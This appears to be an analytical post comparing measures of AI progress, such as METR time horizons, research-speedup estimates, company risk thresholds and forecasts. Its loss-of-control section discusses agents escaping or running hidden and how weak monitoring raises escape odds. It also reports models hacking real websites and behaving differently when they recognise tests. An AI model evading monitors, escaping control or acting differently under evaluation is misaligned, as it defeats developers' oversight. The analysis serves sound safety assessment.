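Charts of AI progress do not necessarily conflict when one shows a steady rise and another an explosion. Lewis argues that the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons give much the same picture on different scales. The horizons measure task length in minutes, and nobody knows how to convert minutes into equal steps of ability. If ability were proportional to minutes, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it, which few people would believe.

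Differences in definition don't explain every conflict. The developers in the early-2025 trial misjudged the same quantity that METR measured, so their error casts doubt on surveys of time savings. The slower growth of OpenAI's internal horizon is also hard to explain by definitions alone.

The evidence on context is puzzling too. If newcomers need at least five times as long as maintainers, issues that took maintainers 1.3 hours should count as tasks of more than six hours on METR's scale. Yet an agent with a one-hour horizon passed 38% of them, far more than expected unless its success rate falls very slowly with task length. These well-documented projects may have been easier for newcomers than the code on which Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers, or 18 issues may be too few to tell.

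Task length doesn't always predict success. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on it, and METR had no explanation for this. Prices may not track hours well, but if they do, even some software work has no meaningful time horizon.

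## Which measure fits which risk

A company can speed up AI research with agents that need constant help, and a criminal can benefit from a chatbot that never finishes a job alone. But an agent that has escaped human control gets no help. Forecasters therefore need a different measure for each risk.

| Risk | What to measure | Closest existing evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Research acceleration | How fast a company's models improve | Too high if other causes, such as hiring, contribute |
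| Loss of control | Completion with nobody specifying, checking or repairing the work | Time horizons | Too high, because people write the instructions |
| Loss of control | The same | Records of human interventions | Too low, because people also step in when they needn't |
| Misuse | Uplift for people who lack a skill | Randomised trials with novices | Often too low, because the models are old by the time results appear |

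### Faster research without full automation

If AI speeds up its own development, governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare for each new model, even if every AI researcher keeps their job. AI that only assists researchers can have this effect. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Brinsa reports that METR's account is mainly about AI helping people do research, with only early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

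AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's abilities depend both on the computing power used in training and on how efficiently the developers' methods use it. Suppose the two had contributed equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing as before. If methods now improve *m* times as fast, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (*m* + 1)/2, so doubling the pace requires *m* = 3. If methods had contributed twice as much as computing power, *m* = 2.5 would be enough.

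Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter equally, so that *m* grows with the square root of researchers' speed. To make methods improve two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, though very uncertainly, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

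Speed here means working faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration". At a factor of four, a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have staff who worked four times as fast without it. A factor of ten is worth more than ten times the staff, because large teams lose time to coordination.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The match is weak support, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and people have overestimated such gains before. Kwa's estimate for the spring was much lower, at 2.5 times. In Cotra's model, with equal contributions, that would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. AI improved between the spring and October, but a fourfold rise in researchers' speed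 in so few months would be remarkable, so at least one of these estimates is probably well off.

Other measures of research acceleration have more predictable errors. The share of code that AI writes overstates the acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (August 2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products, but that the company did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast. Field experiments tend to understate the acceleration when developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Time horizons can overstate it because they come from unusually well-specified tasks, or understate it because they leave out everything AI contributes as an assistant.

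### Loss of control and unnoticed work

Loss of control could begin with an agent that copies itself out of a company, or one that keeps running inside it without anyone knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of such hidden deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Time horizons come closest to measuring an agent's ability to carry out a long project alone, because benchmark agents work without help. But people still specify the tasks, so a horizon probably overstates how long a project an agent could complete with no human involvement. A 50% success rate is also too lenient if one mistake would expose the agent.

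Tests against professional standards err in the opposite direction and understate some risks. The maintainers METR recruited rejected some working code only because it was wordy or ignored a project's conventions. An agent copying itself to another server could use such code, because the code only has to run.

The chance that somebody notices a failed attempt matters as much as the agent's ability. Suppose each attempt to escape succeeds 1% of the time, monitoring catches half of the failed attempts, and the company stops the agent the first time it is caught. The agent then has about a 2% chance of escaping before it is stopped. If monitoring catches only 1% of the failed attempts, the same agent has about a 50% chance.

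Anthropic's August risk report partly relies on an argument of this kind. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model would have to think about causing harm so often that Anthropic would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz doubts that the monitoring is good enough. Anthropic did not notice that models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access, or that they had hacked real websites in three incidents, until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records.

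Anthropic also argues that its models are bad at hiding what they do. Much of the evidence comes from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In November, three researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. METR's *Notes* reports that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its argument.

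The outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the risk will grow as models improve unless the safeguards improve too, so measures of unaided ability are especially important for this risk.

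Records of human interventions are a weaker measure of an agent's ability, because people sometimes step in when the agent would have managed alone. They are still useful, because a falling intervention rate means people have fewer chances to notice something wrong, even if the agents' work has improved.

### Who gets the help

Misuse risk depends on whether AI lets people do harm that they couldn't do otherwise. Saving an expert a week of work may hardly matter, but a little advice could matter a great deal if it gets a novice past the one step that had stopped them.

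Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns uplift, while its higher one comes closer to autonomous completion. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model meets the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets the higher one if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 meets the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, that it does not meet the higher one.

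The most direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial published in February 2026. About 150 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with language models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Few people in either group completed the whole series, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based biology tasks therefore seems a poor guide to uplift in the laboratory, where much of the work is manual.

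METR published five lessons that Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, drew from it about the role of such trials in AI safety testing. A trial like this has the great advantage of measuring what people manage to do, and its random assignment shows whether AI made the difference. But a result of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence than it sounds when few people succeed. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% with it, a trial with 75 people in each group would detect this doubling at most about one time in five.

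Newer models also come out while a trial runs and its organisers analyse the results, so the measured uplift tends to be too low for current systems. The setting can raise success rates, since participants get a working laboratory that a criminal would have to find. But a determined group might work for longer than the participants and bring some training.

Exercises with experts show that time savings can be misleading. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 in two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which means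 the graders did not expect the plans to work.

### How companies word their thresholds

AI companies also set thresholds for automated research that are supposed to trigger stronger precautions. Some thresholds depend on whether AI can replace a researcher, and others on whether it has sped up progress by a certain factor. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework used both kinds. Its "critical" level required either a research agent better than any human scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A lower level required AI to have an effect comparable to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one level for AI that substantially accelerates progress and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost.

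Anthropic's current wording, in force since July 2026, uses a speedup factor and doesn't require AI to be able to replace any researcher. As Cotra explains, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

Whether a model meets a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "well below" its human researchers and engineers, so the model would not have been close to a threshold based on replacing them. Two months later, the company wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold based on a factor of two.

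Scores on the two kinds of measure can also rise by different amounts. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On Anthropic's general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or roughly a month of progress. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic built the model for internal research and did not give it much else.

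#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its review of the February risk report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. For the August report, METR saw a private version and extensive internal data. It found that the risk from the July models was low and that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold marks a speed at which precautions should begin, and research can go twice as fast without causing a catastrophe.

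In the private version, Anthropic thought its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR still suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement that the factor was below two.

Cotra concludes from METR's later assessment that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but METR's assessment and the threshold use different baselines. AI was already helping researchers by the end of METR's baseline period, so the speed-up over a time without AI could be larger. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow during that period, in which case the speed-up over its fastest earlier rate would be smaller. METR's uncertainty range is too wide to say with confidence whether the speed-up is above or below a factor of two.

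METR (2026) evaluated what Claude Mythos 5.2 could do by itself. It found the model substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, based mainly on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It reached this view by 23 September, before it had finished its much deeper assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

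Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz strongly objects, citing METR's new estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's doubt about full automation does not answer this objection, because the threshold can be crossed without it. In its earlier test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR avoided the confusion by asking whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to judge compliance with Anthropic's policy.

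### How forecasts use the measures

Forecasting models use these measures to estimate when AI will reach certain capabilities. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, extends METR's time-horizon trend to the point where AI could take over a company's coding, then estimates how much that would speed up research. The result depends heavily on the time horizon assumed to be long enough for AI to take over the coding. The table starts from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and applies two of METR's estimated doubling times.

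| Horizon required | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | November 2027 |

Requiring a one-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon delays the date by 10 to 15 months. Lowering the starting horizon from 12 hours to 7 delays it by only about three months at the slower rate. The gap between benchmarks and real research matters more. If agents' horizons on a company's own tasks are 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, as Naam calculated for OpenAI, agents need about five more doublings, which take nearly two years at the slower rate.

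METR reports that a simpler model by Thomas Kwa, based on the AI Futures Model, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The model has only eight parameters, so readers can more easily see which assumptions drive the date. If people must still do the other 1% at their old speed, the formula for a partly automated job limits the speed-up to a factor of 100, which would still be enormous.

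#### Two forecasts that were too low

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, ranging from about 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 (80th percentile). The older trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate because growth seemed to be speeding up.

Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Cotra then raised the forecast to more than 100 hours on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In March, METR put the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range from 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Extending METR's trend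 from Opus 4.6 gives a year-end horizon of about 70 to 160 hours, depending on the doubling time. Even starting from 7 hours gives about 40 hours at the slower doubling rate. The original median forecast was almost certainly too low, though the revised one is hard to check because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below the factor of about 1.7 that METR's central figures imply for AI's contribution at Anthropic. But the forecast may have been about right for the industry. When METR included models from all developers, its overall ratio fell to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase too, it contributed a factor of about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range.

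Experts do not always underestimate AI. Before METR's first developer trial, they predicted that AI would save a lot of time, but it slowed the developers down. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and METR's view of Mythos 5.2 suggests that this is unlikely to happen in the remaining weeks. These forecasts concern different quantities, so predicting progress too slowly on one is little reason to adjust another.

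The *AI 2027* scenario projected far longer horizons than OpenAI's and Google's internal data showed. Yet Mowshowitz judges that a doubled pace at Anthropic puts AI several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The comparison is weaker because the companies differ, but research can apparently accelerate with agents much less autonomous than the scenario assumed.

### Time horizons as an early warning

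Time horizons are useful as a leading indicator because METR can measure them when a model is released or earlier, while usage records and trials have to wait until people have learned to use the model. The measurements also cover models going back to 2019, and help from users can't inflate them.

Measures of what AI does alone worked well for ruling out danger from weaker models. In 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, meaning it would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person that long. The range was from 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk step for both automated research and "rogue replication", in which an AI copies itself and keeps itself running. An agent that fails half of three-hour tasks is unlikely to manage a research project lasting weeks, so the judgement did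 not depend on a precise number.

A benchmark no longer gives that reassurance when it can't set an upper limit, as happened with Claude Mythos 5. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR now needs tasks of 16 hours to five days. It also objects that METR doesn't test models in Claude Code or Codex, which many developers use, but METR had published measurements with both in February.

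Longer tasks may not solve the problem. Planned Obsolescence points out that several people can't usefully split the job of debugging one failing test, but a month-long project often consists of parts that a team can work on at the same time. If every large project were a collection of two-week tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months.

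A colleague of Cotra's suggests measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. A project that takes one person 2,000 hours might take ten people working in parallel 200 hours each. It would count as a 2,000-hour task on METR's scale, but as a 200-hour task if measured by the team's time. The two measures hardly differ for tasks of a few hours, so the choice did not matter much until recently. If the team's time is the better measure, horizons on METR's scale could now start to rise much faster without a matching jump in ability.

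Horizons are also a limited guide to the risks of automated research. Anthropic's pace seems to have roughly doubled while METR still thought that the company's best models could not do the research alone. The steep rise in horizons over the same period gave some warning that change was coming, but it could not show how much acceleration would follow, because that depended on how well people and agents worked together. On balance, horizons are more useful for showing that a weak model is safe than for judging how dangerous a strong one is.

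### Indicators from inside the research process

Companies could track the automation of their research more directly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, with particular attention to the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more and by leaving detailed logs. It could also widen the gap if agents produce more than people can review, or if researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors.

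Some of the metrics reveal much more than others about human involvement:

| Indicator | What it could show |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Hours that people spend checking and repairing AI's work |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Which important decisions people still make |
| Lists of AI permissions | What agents may do without asking |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors people failed to catch |
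| Incidents of AI subversion | Cases in which AI undermined its developers' control |
| Staff numbers, computing power and spending | Whether AI is replacing labour, but not who steers the work |

Researchers' time is the closest to a direct measure of intervention, provided companies separate checking and repair from other work. Permission lists record how much freedom a company grants an agent, but people may still watch everything it does. A count of corrections per completed task would add a good deal of information, and OpenAI's data on interventions show that companies can collect something similar.

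Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough. They recommend that companies start with the ones that are easy to collect, including permission lists, researchers' time and AI use in high-stakes decisions. Companies may not want to publish all of this, so the paper also suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Outsiders could meanwhile estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources.

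Combining the metrics matters most when human involvement falls. If researchers spend half as long checking AI agents' work, the agents may have become more reliable or the researchers more careless. A review of past work could distinguish these explanations by showing whether the researchers had missed more errors.
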